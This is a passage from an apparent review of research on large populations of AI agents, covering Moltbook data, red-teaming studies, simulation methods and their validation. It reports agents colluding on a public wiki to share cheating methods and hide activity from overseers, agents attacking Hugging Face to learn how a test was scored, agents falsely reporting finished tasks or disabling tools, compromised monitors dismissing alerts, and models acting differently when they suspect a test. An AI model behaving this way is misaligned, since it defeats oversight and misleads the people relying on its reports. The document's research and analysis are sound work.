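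Li treats the restart after the shutdown as a test of the method. Among accounts that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall, which suggests that people were the first to return. But Li also attributes a high share of regular accounts in the days after the restart to scheduled agents resuming before their owners did. These explanations can't both be right, particularly since every agent needed new credentials.

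The evidence about particular accounts is stronger. Four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, almost all of them on a single day. These made up 32% of all comments in the first part of the data. When more than one of the four commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li infers that one person controlled all four with a script, although their comments varied more in content than those of a typical account.

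Li also looked for the origin of six themes that had attracted attention. None began with a clearly autonomous account, and three, including Crustafarianism and the claims of consciousness, began with irregular ones. Agents wrote about "my human" because Moltbook's instructions suggested the phrase. Manifestos against humanity fell from 0.43% of posts before the shutdown to 0.06% afterwards. Li attributes the drop to people losing access, though the joke may also have lost its appeal.

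Milder disparagement lasted longer. *How Agents Represent Humans* (Xu, Wu and Chang, 2026) examined about 1.1 million posts up to April and found 5,248 sentences that judged humans as a group on competence, morality, friendliness or autonomy. Just over half of these were negative judgements of competence. Such sentences were rare, but agents that regularly read that human judgement is unreliable might come to give it less weight.

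Human influence is also a matter of degree. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that owners write the files that set an agent's personality, beliefs and posting habits, so an agent that keeps to its schedule may still be expressing opinions its owner chose. The study also found that people had run spam and prompt injection campaigns on the site.

This problem most weakens claims that norms or beliefs arose among the agents, because those claims require that the agents wrote the posts themselves. Manik and Wang assume that their data contain nothing written by people, which nobody could have verified. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) more cautiously presents its results as patterns on the site rather than clean evidence about autonomous agents. The problem weakens findings about security much less, because an agent that reads a malicious post is in the same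 danger whether a person or a model wrote it.

### Six agents and twenty researchers

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran a much smaller study, *Agents of Chaos*, in which they knew which messages came from people. They let twenty AI researchers interact with six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and encouraged them to try to break the agents. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual computer, a long-term memory, an email account and access to the chat service Discord. The agents could run any command on their computers and rewrite their own instructions.

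The paper describes eleven failures. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed private information, accepted a false identity and wasted computing resources in endless loops. Some reported finishing tasks that they had not finished. One agent had no tool for deleting an email that contained a secret, so it disabled its whole email program without properly checking that the secret was gone.

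Most of these failures can occur with one agent and one person, but at least two of the cases depended on contact between agents. In one, agents shared knowledge, and in another, a libellous claim circulated among them. Shapira and colleagues also report that unsafe practices passed from agent to agent. Contact could also help. In one of the failed attempts, the agents coordinated over a suspicious request to look at their configuration files.

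The study shows that such failures are possible with recent models and ordinary tools. It can't show how common they are, because the researchers looked for them and selected the most instructive. The agents also did little on their own, since people started most of their actions and scheduled tasks often failed to run. Each agent had a designated owner, so the setting was a little like a multi-principal system, but everyone involved was in the same study and had no real interests at stake.

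### OpenAI's agents on a German wiki

Two cases from mid-2026 involved far more cooperation between agents, and nobody had planned either. The first took place on DseWiki, a largely dormant German site for programmers that anyone can edit. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that agents posted 18,000 messages over six weeks under 3,700 self-chosen names. One agent may have used several names, so the number of agents is unknown. Reuters, which broke the story, reported more than 15,000 edits.

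According to a timeline by the software developer Simon Willison, the agents began posting on the wiki on 24 May. They made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June, stopped on 22 June, and returned briefly at the start of July.

*OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that agents OpenAI was testing used the wiki as a message board to exchange answers and advice on how to cheat. They also discussed how to hide what they were doing from people. When the site's moderator deleted their pages, they made backup copies. According to Business Today (2026), the moderator spent tens of hours dealing with the agents over six weeks of evenings.

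OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it. The company called it a case of misalignment and said the industry has no standard for disclosing such cases. Its statement did not say when it found out, but unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks. Nightingale, the research group that discovered the edits, noticed that the activity stopped abruptly after visits to the wiki from addresses linked to OpenAI. The researchers infer that employees saw the messages and shut the agents down.

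Nightingale's researchers found the messages in late August, while searching the internet for unauthorised activity by agents. The agents had left almost two months earlier. The only outsider known to have noticed them while they were there was the moderator, who took the posts for spam. Similar activity on other neglected sites could easily have gone unnoticed.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

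The second case is the attack on Hugging Face in July. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in a test of hacking skills and meant to keep them isolated from each other. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board in less than a week. About 700 of these agents later took part in the attack.

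Many of these agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to pass anyway. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal answers. They joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their task. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds in a summary that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Most of them ran on an unreleased OpenAI model known for its persistence, and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

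The agents achieved things together that none could have achieved alone. METR found that some risked failing their own task to gather information for the others, and that one agent gave out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Group dynamics therefore played a part in the attack, since an agent working alone would have had no others to take such risks for.

The numbers are more reliable than the account of the agents' motives, which rests on what the agents wrote while reasoning. Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They received about 1,300 long transcripts, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI set the scope of the investigation, which excluded a later compromise of its own systems, and could remove confidential information from the report. METR says nothing important to its conclusions was missing,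 except where the report notes it. It also acknowledges that a wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced how it edited the report. David Krueger, a researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that such groups depend on OpenAI's goodwill for access.

All the agents in both cases belonged to OpenAI, so the cases are not evidence about multi-principal systems. Agents trying to pass the same kind of test have good reason to share what they learn. Agents working for rival companies might keep it to themselves, mislead each other, or be quicker to report a competitor's agent that broke the rules. Agents on Moltbook have thousands of different owners, but the site gives them nothing to bargain over.

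The wiki case, however, gives some idea of how hard a large population is to control. The agents all belonged to OpenAI, yet they used a public website as a message board for four weeks before the activity first stopped.

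## How simulations of agent populations are built

In a simulation, unlike on Moltbook, one research team runs every agent, so it can change one thing and run the whole population again.

### One simulation, step by step

In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, Magistrali and Shani (2026) built a simulation small enough to follow in full. It tested whether a few compromised agents could get a group of security monitors to ignore alerts.

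All 12 agents run on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. A prompt tells each agent that it is a security monitor and must either escalate an alert for human review or dismiss it. The agent's goal is to make the same choice as its partner. It has no tools and remembers only its last five encounters, including both agents' choices.

The environment is a single alert that stays the same throughout a run. In the main experiments, the alert concerns a backup, and the evidence is deliberately borderline. Any agent can meet any other, but neither sees the other's choice before making its own, so agents influence each other only through memory.

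In each round, a program draws 12 random pairs, which gives every agent two encounters on average. The program puts an agent's memories into its prompt, gets the probability of each answer from the model, and picks an answer at random according to those probabilities. It then updates both partners' memories and logs the probabilities. The probabilities are more informative than the choices, since two agents with a 51% and a 99% chance of dismissing the alert will often both dismiss it.

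After 15 rounds with only honest agents, the program replaces some of them with agents that always dismiss the alert. The researchers vary only the number of agents replaced. With two, four and five replacements, the remaining honest agents dismissed the alert with average probabilities of 0.61, 0.66 and 0.68, respectively.

Magistrali and Shani had forecast 0.60, 0.65 and 0.68 from honest rounds alone. They measured how likely an agent was to dismiss the alert when it remembered zero to five dismissals by its partners. If k of the 12 agents always dismiss and the others do so with probability m, an encounter produces a dismissal with probability ((12 − k)m + k)/12. The forecast is the value of m at which agents whose memories fill with dismissals at that rate go on to dismiss with probability m.

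Each of these steps can be far more elaborate. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku et al., 2026) describes a simulated town, built by the company Emergence AI, where ten agents live for 15 days. Every agent has a role, such as engineer or conflict mediator, and three kinds of memory: a record of events, a diary and notes on its relationships. It can use more than 120 tools, but some work only in certain places. To vote, for example, an agent must go to the town hall. Weather, news and web pages come from the real world. The researchers ran five towns that differed only in the model behind the agents. All ten agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 survived and committed no crimes. Those running on Grok 4.1 Fast fought and set fires, and none survived beyond the fourth day.

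The order in which agents act can change a simulation's result, even when the agents themselves are identical. Some simulations update one agent at a time, while in *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors* (2026) all agents decide at once from the same snapshot. In the restaurant example, 1,000 agents arrived one after another and each tried to hold three of 1,200 tables, which left 600 users with none. If the booking site had instead collected all 3,000 requests and granted 1,200 at random, each request would have had a 40% chance of success, and only about 216 users would have had no table (1,000 × 0.6³).

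What agents can see may matter as much. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) simulated 50 agents that had no memory but could see all the others' current opinions. On one contested topic, with agents running on Gemma 3 27B, adding 35 stubborn agents reversed the majority view, and it stayed reversed after they left. But the security monitors drifted back towards their original behaviour after the adversaries left. This might be because the agents could see different things or because they ran on different models. De Marzo and colleagues found no lasting reversal on the same topic with Llama 3.1 8B, the monitors' model.

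### Measurements and error bars

Some measurements apply only to a population. Akkil and colleagues track 11 of them, including the number of survivors, the number of crimes, the share of votes in favour of proposals and how evenly credits are spread among the agents. Magistrali and Shani also record whether adversaries have "captured" the group. They count a group as captured when at least 75% of the honest agents' latest choices were dismissals for three rounds in a row.

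A complete log lets researchers check whether what agents told each other was true. The town that ran on Claude had no crimes, but its records showed 18 cases in which an agent begged for credits by falsely claiming to have none. Searching the logs automatically was less reliable. In a town with several models, a language model flagged 28 statements as deceptive, but only 12 were confirmed against the records.

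Runs of the same simulation differ because the program draws the pairs and the answers at random, so researchers repeat the simulation with different random seeds, the starting numbers for these draws. If n runs have a standard deviation of s, the standard error of their average is s/√n. With five adversaries among the monitors, four runs had a standard deviation of 0.034, so the standard error was 0.034/√4 = 0.017. The average was only 0.027 higher than with four adversaries, so four runs are too few to be confident that the fifth adversary made a difference. Halving the standard error would take 16 runs.

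Adding agents to a simulation is no substitute for running it more times, because agents in the same run influence each other and so don't provide independent results. In *WolfSociety*, a study of market manipulation, Zhang, Lu-Liang and colleagues (2026) account for this by resampling whole runs. They draw 12 runs at random from the original 12, with some repeated and others left out, and recalculate the result. They do this 10,000 times and use the middle 95% of the results as the error bar. Akkil and colleagues ran each of their towns several times and report that the overall pattern recurred, but they publish figures from only one run per town, without error bars.

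### From 25 agents to a billion

Later simulations followed the design of Generative Agents, a simulated town of 25 agents that Park and colleagues built in 2023 using GPT-3.5. Each agent kept a record of what it had seen, retrieved the entries most relevant to its current situation, and occasionally summarised them into broader conclusions. The agents were meant to behave believably like people, for example by passing on an invitation to a party.

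Concordia, a software library that Google DeepMind released in the same year, has no fixed setting or number of agents. An agent describes in ordinary language the action it is attempting, and a "game master", usually also a language model, determines what happens, as in a tabletop role-playing game. This lets researchers set up new scenarios quickly, but the rules of a scenario are consistent only if the game master's answers are.

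Later projects simulated larger populations. Project Sid (2024), from the company Altera, placed up to about 1,000 agents in the video game Minecraft, where they took on specialised jobs and spread a religion. OASIS (2024) simulates social networks such as X and Reddit with up to a million agents. AgentSociety (2025) simulates the daily lives of more than 10,000 city residents to study topics such as political polarisation and the effects of a universal basic income. In *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025), Guan, He and colleagues used Light Society, the largest simulation so far, to study how opinions spread.

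Nearly all of the large simulations imitate human society. The model plays a person, often one with a specified age, income and education, and the simulation succeeds if the results resemble what people do. Safety researchers want to know what AI agents will do when they act as themselves, so they can learn little about a million purchasing agents by simulating a million voters. Simulations of deployed agents are much smaller, and Magentic Marketplace, with 400 agents, is among the larger ones. Emergence World falls between these two types. Its agents do not imitate particular people, but they have tools for hugging and punching each other, which few companies will give to the agents they deploy.

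| Simulation | Agents | What chooses their actions | What it represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative Agents | 25 | GPT-3.5 | People in a small town |
| Project Sid | Up to about 1,000 | Models from one company | A society in Minecraft |
| OASIS | Up to 1 million | Mainly Llama 3 8B | Users of social networks |
| AgentSociety | Over 10,000 | Language models | City residents |
| Light Society, by Guan and colleagues | 1 billion | A table of stored answers | People influencing each other's opinions |
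| Magentic Marketplace | 400 | Commercial and open models | Agents that buy and sell |
| Emergence World, by Akkil and colleagues | 10 per town | Four commercial models | Agents left to run for weeks |
| WolfSociety, by Zhang and colleagues | 100 to 2,000 | Mostly fixed rules | Traders, some of them manipulators |

### What a million agents would cost

Companies that sell access to language models charge by the token, a unit of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. If a million agents take 100 steps each and every step uses 2,000 tokens, the run uses 1,000,000 × 100 × 2,000 = 200 billion tokens, which cost $200,000 at $1 per million tokens and $2 million at $10.

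Developers charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads. Suppose an agent reads 1,800 tokens per step and writes 200. At launch prices, the run would cost about $59,000 on DeepSeek V3.2 ($0.28 per million tokens read and $0.42 per million written), $280,000 on Claude Haiku 4.5 ($1 and $5) and $840,000 on Claude Sonnet 4.6 ($3 and $15).

But 2,000 tokens per step is very little for an agent with tools and a long memory. If an agent rereads its whole history at every step, and the history grows by 200 tokens each time, 100 steps take about a million tokens (200 × (1 + 2 + … + 100)) instead of 200,000, so the run costs five times as much before any discount for repeated text. If every agent also reads every other agent's opinion, as in the experiments by De Marzo and colleagues, doubling the population doubles both the number of prompts and the length of the list of opinions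 in each, so the cost of reading opinions quadruples.

Error bars multiply the bill again. Comparing two versions of the $200,000 simulation, with 12 runs of each, would cost $4.8 million.

### Ways to cut the cost

The simplest way to save money is to call the model only for agents that have something to do. According to *ScaleSim* (2026), only a small fraction of the agents in a large simulation are active at any step. If 1% of them act at each step, the $200,000 run costs $2,000. This suits a social network, where most users are idle at any moment. But someone has to choose which agents are active, and if only 1% of traders can act at each step, the simulation can never show all of them selling at once after the same false headline.

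Another approach is to let one agent represent many similar ones, as in *APS* (2026), which also includes a way to limit the resulting bias. Using one model call to decide for 1,000 agents cuts the cost by a factor of 1,000. But if all 1,000 copy the decision, their actions are perfectly correlated, and the simulation shows herding that might not occur in reality. Researchers can avoid this by drawing each agent's action separately from the representative's probabilities, but they may still miss a single unusual agent whose behavior affects the rest. Among the 100 mathematicians in Google DeepMind's experiment, for example, the cheating began with one agent's discovery.

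Researchers can also replace the language model with a smaller one trained to imitate it, a technique called distillation. For each topic in Light Society, Guan and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash to determine the outcome of about 400,000 encounters in which one person tries to influence another, then trained a small network to predict those outcomes. The simulation uses 10,000 personal profiles and three opinions (agree, disagree and neutral), so there are 10,000 × 10,000 × 3 × 3 = 900 million possible encounters. The researchers stored the network's prediction for each one in a table, and the billion-agent simulation looked up outcomes there instead of calling a language model. On average, 100,000 agents share each profile and differ only in their opinions and connections, so the population is less varied than its size suggests.

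Guan and colleagues tested five types of stand-in on the claim that AI will cause mass unemployment. Even the most accurate version of each type misjudged the share of encounters that change somebody's mind by 9 to 19 percentage points. Accuracy on single encounters was also a poor predictor of accuracy on this overall share. On another topic, a version of the network with an accuracy score of 0.843 misjudged the share by 7.1 points, while a version that scored 0.835 misjudged it by 2.5. Five runs of the billion-agent simulation differed by less than 0.01%, but that doesn't show the table is right, because a wrong table gives nearly the same wrong result every time.

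Distillation is even riskier when the simulated subjects are AI agents. The distilled model learns what the original usually does, but safety may depend on something the original does once in 10,000 steps. Schmidt Sciences' call for research proposals, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, invites work on small models that can serve as "faithful proxies for frontier agents", so the funders evidently don't consider the problem solved.

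When agents can face only a few situations, researchers can store the original model's answers instead of imitating it. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, did this for the naming game, with words in place of letters. With two words and a memory of up to five games, an agent can be in only 1,365 states. The researchers obtained the model's probabilities for each state once and checked that the stored version behaved like the model. This made 1,000 runs per condition practical. Larger populations were more predictable. For one pair of words and agents based on GPT-4o, the favoured word won 63% of runs in the smallest population they compared and every run in the largest. The method would not work for an agent that reads email, because nobody can list every email it might receive.

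Simulations need the least computing power when few or no agents use language models. According to *GenWorld* (2026), the city simulator MobileCity turns off its language models at large scale, which makes it faster but less realistic. In the market that Zhang and colleagues simulated, at most 10 of 2,000 agents used a language model. As the population grew from 100 to 2,000, the share of manipulators needed to cause a collapse in half of all runs fell from 4.7% to 2.2%, although the number needed rose from about 5 to 44. A version with no language models produced a similar pattern in populations of up to 1,000, so the result is probably due more to the rules of the simulated market than to the behavior of AI agents.

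### An experiment on group size

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) set out to study AI assistants rather than simulated people. Their motivating example was assistants with different owners sharing an online service that slows down for everyone if too many use it heavily. They hypothesised that assistants can each serve their own user competently and still produce a bad result for all, and they tested how this depends on group size.

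They represented the problem with three simple games of 20 rounds. In the one closest to the online service, n agents harvest a shared stock. Each takes either a restrained share, 1/(2n) of the stock, or a greedy one, twice as large. If R is what remains and K is the full stock, the stock in the next round is

R + 2R(1 − R/K), up to a maximum of K

If every agent is restrained, half the stock remains and grows back to K, but if every agent is greedy, nothing remains and harvesting ends permanently. A single greedy agent lowers the next round's stock by 16% in a group of four but by less than 1% in a group of 64, so in the larger group the damage it does barely affects it.

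Willis and colleagues generated strategies with Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. They told each model to be selfish or collective, or used a synonym for one of those words. The model described a strategy in words and then turned it into a computer program. The researchers collected 9,216 programs, 512 for each combination of model, instruction and game. The programs then played without the models, which made groups of hundreds practical. Each program received the number of others that had cooperated in the previous round but could not communicate with them.

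In the main experiment, each of 512 users had an assistant with one of the three models and one of the two instructions. The assistants played in random groups of four or, in a separate version, 64. After each set of games, every user looked at one other user's score and either kept their own model and instruction or copied the other user's. They were more likely to copy when the other user's score was higher. This continued for 2,000 generations, and the researchers repeated the process 100 times for each game and group size.

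The table gives averages over the last 100 generations. Welfare is 0% for the worst possible total result in a game and 100% for the best. The standard errors are at most two percentage points.

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest a shared stock | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |
| Pay into a fund that benefits everybody | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
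| Avert a disaster if at least half contribute | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |

Small groups probably did better because some, by chance, consisted entirely of collective assistants. If half of all users choose the collective instruction, this happens in one in 16 groups of four, and those groups earn enough for others to copy them. It practically never happens in a group of 64.

Bad results sometimes occurred even without selfish users. In a separate test without copying, Gemini's programs harvested well in groups of four, whatever the mix of instructions. In groups of 64, they achieved only half of the possible welfare even when every program came from the collective instruction.

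Part of the effect of group size follows from the rules of the games. The fund game doubles each contribution and splits the result equally among all players. A player who pays in $1 gets back 50 cents in a group of four and about 3 cents in a group of 64, so any self-interested player has less reason to contribute in a large group. Many real shared resources have the same property, so the design is reasonable, but the experiment doesn't establish that language models handle such situations worse than people would.

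Willis and colleagues present the results as signs of risk, not predictions. Cooperation depended on how strongly users favoured successful peers, although large groups carried more risk throughout. The models were small and ran at low reasoning effort, and the assistants could not build reputations, punish greed or change their programs during a game. A deployed assistant might notice that the service was failing and try something its developers had never considered, which could help or make things worse.

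## How far simulation results can be trusted

MIT Technology Review reported in June 2026 that Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind and James Fox of Schmidt Sciences see realistic simulation as the only way to find out what large populations of agents will do. Both work for organisations that fund such simulations. They have a point, because nobody can observe a population that doesn't exist yet, but other kinds of evidence can also help predict what it will do.

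### Whether simulation is the only way

Theory is the alternative that needs the least computing. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) ran 9,600 groups, normally of 32 agents, that exchanged messages about a two-sided question for eight rounds. They then fitted a model that physicists use for magnets, in which an agent is more likely to hold an opinion if it was already inclined towards it and if its friendly contacts hold it. Given only the agents' first opinions, the model predicted better than standard methods how individual agents would change their minds on new questions and in new kinds of network. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) describes statistical models that can run on a laptop and reproduce eight well-known simulations, including OASIS and AgentSociety.

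These results are evidence against the need for realistic simulations, since much of the detail in those simulations made little difference to the overall outcome. They are weaker evidence against the need for simulation itself, because both projects first had to collect decisions from language models, and because choosing between two opinions is much simpler than working with email, money and a hundred tools.

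Field observation and incidents show what agents do, including things nobody would have thought to simulate, such as 1,200 agents meeting on an unsanctioned message board. But people steered an unknown share of the activity on Moltbook, and incidents are discovered partly by chance. Nobody knows how many similar groups of agents caused no trouble, so we can't use incidents to estimate how often such failures happen.

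Staged release means admitting a few agents first and more later. In the restaurant example, a booking site could predict the shortage by counting held tables, because its first 100 agents would have taken a quarter of them. If it counted only complaints, it would notice nothing until the 401st agent arrived. Staged release can work well, but only where somebody controls admission, and any mistake harms real customers. Simulation is the only one of these methods that lets researchers watch a dangerous population fail without exposing anyone to it.

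### Matching people and matching agents

Simulations of people and simulations of deployed agents have to match different things, and most research on validation is about matching people.

The best-known critique is Larooij and Törnberg's *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (2025). Long before language models, social scientists used agent-based modelling to simulate societies of simple programmed individuals. Critics complained that modellers could adjust the rules until they got almost any result. Language models make the individuals more lifelike, but Larooij and Törnberg argue that they make validation harder. Nobody can trace why a model gave a particular answer, the answer may differ next time, and models often portray social groups as stereotypes.

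One review covered 35 studies in which interacting language-model agents represented people, selected by following up references and screening 209 candidates from a March 2025 search of an academic database. Fifteen relied entirely on subjective evidence, such as whether the behaviour looked believable, and 22 used it as their main evidence. Some used a language model as the judge. Most studies ran their simulation only once. Those that used real data often checked the wrong thing. For example, showing that simulated posts are written like real ones adds little support to a study of how a social network's algorithm affects its users.

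Cost helps to explain the single runs. Larooij and Törnberg estimate that a small simulation of 100 agents costs $5 on a very cheap model. Trying ten values for each of two settings, with ten runs per combination, takes 1,000 runs and costs $5,000. On GPT-4.1, at $100 a run, the same exercise would cost $100,000. (They print half a million, apparently by mistake.)

One person classified all 35 studies, so another reader might have counted a little differently. The field is also much larger now. *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (2026) reports that a Google Scholar search for "LLM social simulation" returned 4,200 results for the first three months of 2026. Practice doesn't seem to have improved much, though. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) criticizes much of the literature for still offering a few selected transcripts as evidence of realism.

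Defenders of the method accept much of this. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) argues that theoretical objections have limits and that rigorous testing has to settle the matter. For AI safety, a better reply is that the review left out simulations in which models don't represent people. When a model plays an AI agent, researchers are studying the model itself. Absurd politeness is a flaw in a simulated voter, but companies may deploy purchasing agents that behave that way. The objection to single runs still applies, and Akkil and colleagues acknowledge that the single runs they published for their simulated towns can't support a ranking of models.

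Simulated people still need to behave like real ones in agent safety research, because people use agents, supervise them and are deceived by them. In *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Behaviors?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) built 30 tests from 15 studies of human subjects. One test checks whether simulated people, like the real ones studied, reveal more about themselves on a casual web page than on a formal one. Twelve models had average scores between 50 and 64 out of 100, and newer or larger models didn't reliably do better.

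These scores are hard to interpret. For the 11 tests of behaviour, the researchers divide the rate of a behaviour in one condition by the rate in the other and convert this ratio, r, into a score. If r is above 1, the effect has the right direction and the score is

50 + 50 × ln(r)/ln(100), up to a maximum of 100

The formula doesn't include the size of the human effect. If people were 1.4 times as likely to reveal something on the casual page, a simulation that reproduced this exactly would score 54, while one that exaggerated it to 63 times would score 95. A simulation that showed no difference between the pages would score 50. The scores above 95 that some configurations reached on these tests therefore don't show a close match, and the low averages may partly reflect the formula. The other 19 tests do measure distance from the human results. All 30 tests examine people one at a time,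 so even a perfect score would not show that a simulated crowd behaves like a real one.

### Sensitivity to wording

*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao et al., 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of agents played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players earned 3 points if they both cooperated and 1 if neither did. If only one cooperated, that player got nothing and the other got 5. The instructions described every agent as strategic and focused on maximising its payoff, but were written as a paragraph for some agents and a bulleted list for others. With GPT-5.2, agents given the list cooperated 76 percentage points less often than those given the paragraph. The gap depended heavily on the model.

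| Model | Gap in cooperation between the two layouts |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 77 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 76 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | about 36 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | about 1 point |

Other choices mattered much less. Changing how the game's history was presented usually moved the cooperation rate by less than 10 points. In a simulated social network of 100 agents, the length of the agents' memory made no significant difference. Showing them ten posts at a time instead of five slightly increased the share of contact that was between like-minded agents. Researchers can't tell in advance which details will matter.

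Even adding a number to a message can change how a result depends on population size. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies*, told agents how many others had reported a partner for selfishness. The agents' responses did not detectably depend on population size, but they did when the message also gave the reports as a percentage.

If a simulated agent becomes selfish because its instructions are formatted as a list, that is an error in a study of human cooperation, since people don't react to lists that way. But some of this effect is real in a study of deployed agents, because thousands of owners will write instructions in many different styles. Safety researchers need to know if layout changes how those agents behave. A better simulation would draw each agent's instructions from a collection written by real owners instead of giving every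 agent the same wording.

### Stand-in models

Researchers often use small models because the best ones cost too much. Akkil and colleagues chose "Fast", "Flash" and "mini" versions for their towns for that reason. Results from a cheaper model can be misleading, however. In the case shown in the table above, a team that used DeepSeek-V3.2 as a cheap substitute for GPT-5.2 would have wrongly concluded that the layout of instructions was harmless.

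Adding a few expensive frontier agents to a simulated population of cheap ones doesn't necessarily show what would happen with more of them. *Crowded at the Frontier* (2026) mathematically analyses a game in which agents choose between two sides and do best on the less crowded one. It compares frontier agents that all react to the same signal with frontier agents that spread out. The two cases give the same result until the share of frontier agents passes a certain threshold. A test with a handful of frontier agents could therefore look fine whether or not they spread out.

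Results can also change when a simulation is repeated. Wu and Xiao found that uninformed agents' rate of giving to a partner rose from about 60% to 93% within days, although the model's name had not changed. The direction of their main effects was more stable. Agents still gave less to a partner with a bad report and still ignored reports about somebody else.

### Too little variety

A simulation can match the average agent and still get the population's behavior wrong. If its agents are too alike, it can miss a cascade or produce one that more varied agents would not. Suppose each of 100 trading agents sells once a certain number of others, its threshold, have sold. If the thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the first agent sells unprompted, which sets off the second, then the third, until all 100 have sold. The average threshold is 49.5. If every agent instead had a threshold of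 50, the average would be almost the same, but none would sell. If every agent had a threshold of 1, a single outside sale would set off the whole group. The sociologist Mark Granovetter used a similar example in 1978 to explain riots.

*LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) lists a lack of behavioural variety among the main worries about using models to represent people. Larooij and Törnberg's review contains some evidence of this. When simulated Reddit users saw an early like or dislike on a comment, they followed that rating more than real users had.

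Deployed agents may be very alike, as Zhang's three stock-picking models were, but they differ in their instructions, tools, memories and owners. Simulating a population of identical copies shows what would happen in the extreme case where these differences didn't matter, which is useful as long as nobody treats that case as typical.

### Missing incentives and adversaries

Agents in simulations usually play for points that have no use outside the game. In Ye and colleagues' experiment, agents cooperated more when the game was described in moral terms, even though the payoffs were the same. A simulation may not show how competition would affect agents that respond more to the description than to the points.

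Owners face stronger incentives than their agents do, and can replace an agent that earns too little. Few simulations include this, but Willis and colleagues let users copy the choices of more successful users. Without that option, the experiment would not have shown the pressure on users to abandon assistants told to act collectively.

Real attackers also adapt. Lee and Tiwari imitated this by changing their attack to get past a defence that had stopped it. But an attacker with money at stake could keep trying for months, and could attack the payment system or the agents' owners, which the simulation may not include. A defence's success rate against a fixed list of attacks is therefore an upper limit on its success rate against real attackers.

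### Agents that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it suspects a test than when it believes its actions are real. *SayDo* (2026) describes tests in which models controlled robots, sometimes with hazardous instructions. Where researchers could read the models' reasoning, it included suspicion of a test in 19% of single-step episodes and 6% of longer ones. Most of these cases came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of its other episodes.

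Even if suspicion caused the whole difference, it would distort the results only modestly. A model with these rates that was suspicious 19% of the time would act unsafely in 0.19 × 24% + 0.81 × 39% = 36% of episodes, against 39% if it were never suspicious. The true distortion could be smaller, since a model may think of a test mainly when the danger is obvious, in which case suspicion may not be the cause. It could also be larger, since models can be suspicious without writing it down.

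Agents that suspect a test can also behave worse. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce the July attack with other agents, which frequently concluded that they were in a test. One model, GLM 5.2, decided that the test was about capability and took this as a reason to try hacks outside its task. OpenAI's agents had also recognised a well-known evaluation during the real attack, so in this case the suspicion made the reproduction more faithful. It would not do the same for a simulation of booking agents, because a deployed booking agent normally has no reason to think that the restaurant is simulated.

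### Repeating published findings

Language models are trained on the social science that researchers use them to test. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raised this objection to the naming game experiment, in which agents came to agree on a letter. They gave the rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether the game was familiar, what to do after a success and how it would end. Most models identified it as a coordination game and answered that a successful choice is worth repeating. Fewer predicted that everybody would end up agreeing. In this view, the agents may have been reproducing behaviour described in their training data.

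*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) defends the naming game experiment. When asked whether they were facing one opponent or a whole population, the models always answered one opponent. A player who followed the textbook advice for two players would keep using its first successful letter, which would hinder general agreement because different pairs succeed with different letters. Nor would textbook advice lead Llama-3.1-70B agents to prefer M to Q, or to drop a letter that the whole group had already accepted.

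The reply is convincing about the preference for M but less so about agreement in general, because a habit of repeating what worked contributes a lot to forming a convention, wherever the model learned that habit. Barrie and Törnberg's test also has a weakness, because a model that recognises a game when asked about it may not use that knowledge when playing. Flint Ashery and colleagues concede that the worry is serious for the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses. Most models they tried cited published research as the basis for their choices.

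Leakage of textbook material into a model's training data is a serious problem for anyone using simulations to learn about people. It matters less when the subject is deployed agents, because they are trained on the same material and it will affect their behaviour in use too. The remaining risk is that a simulation resembling a famous game prompts textbook behaviour that the agents would not show in ordinary tasks, such as sorting a messy inbox.

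### What good validation requires

The most demanding test is to write down a prediction before running the simulation. Wu and Xiao propose a way to do this for changes in population size. When a mechanism works through a single route, its effect in a population of N agents is

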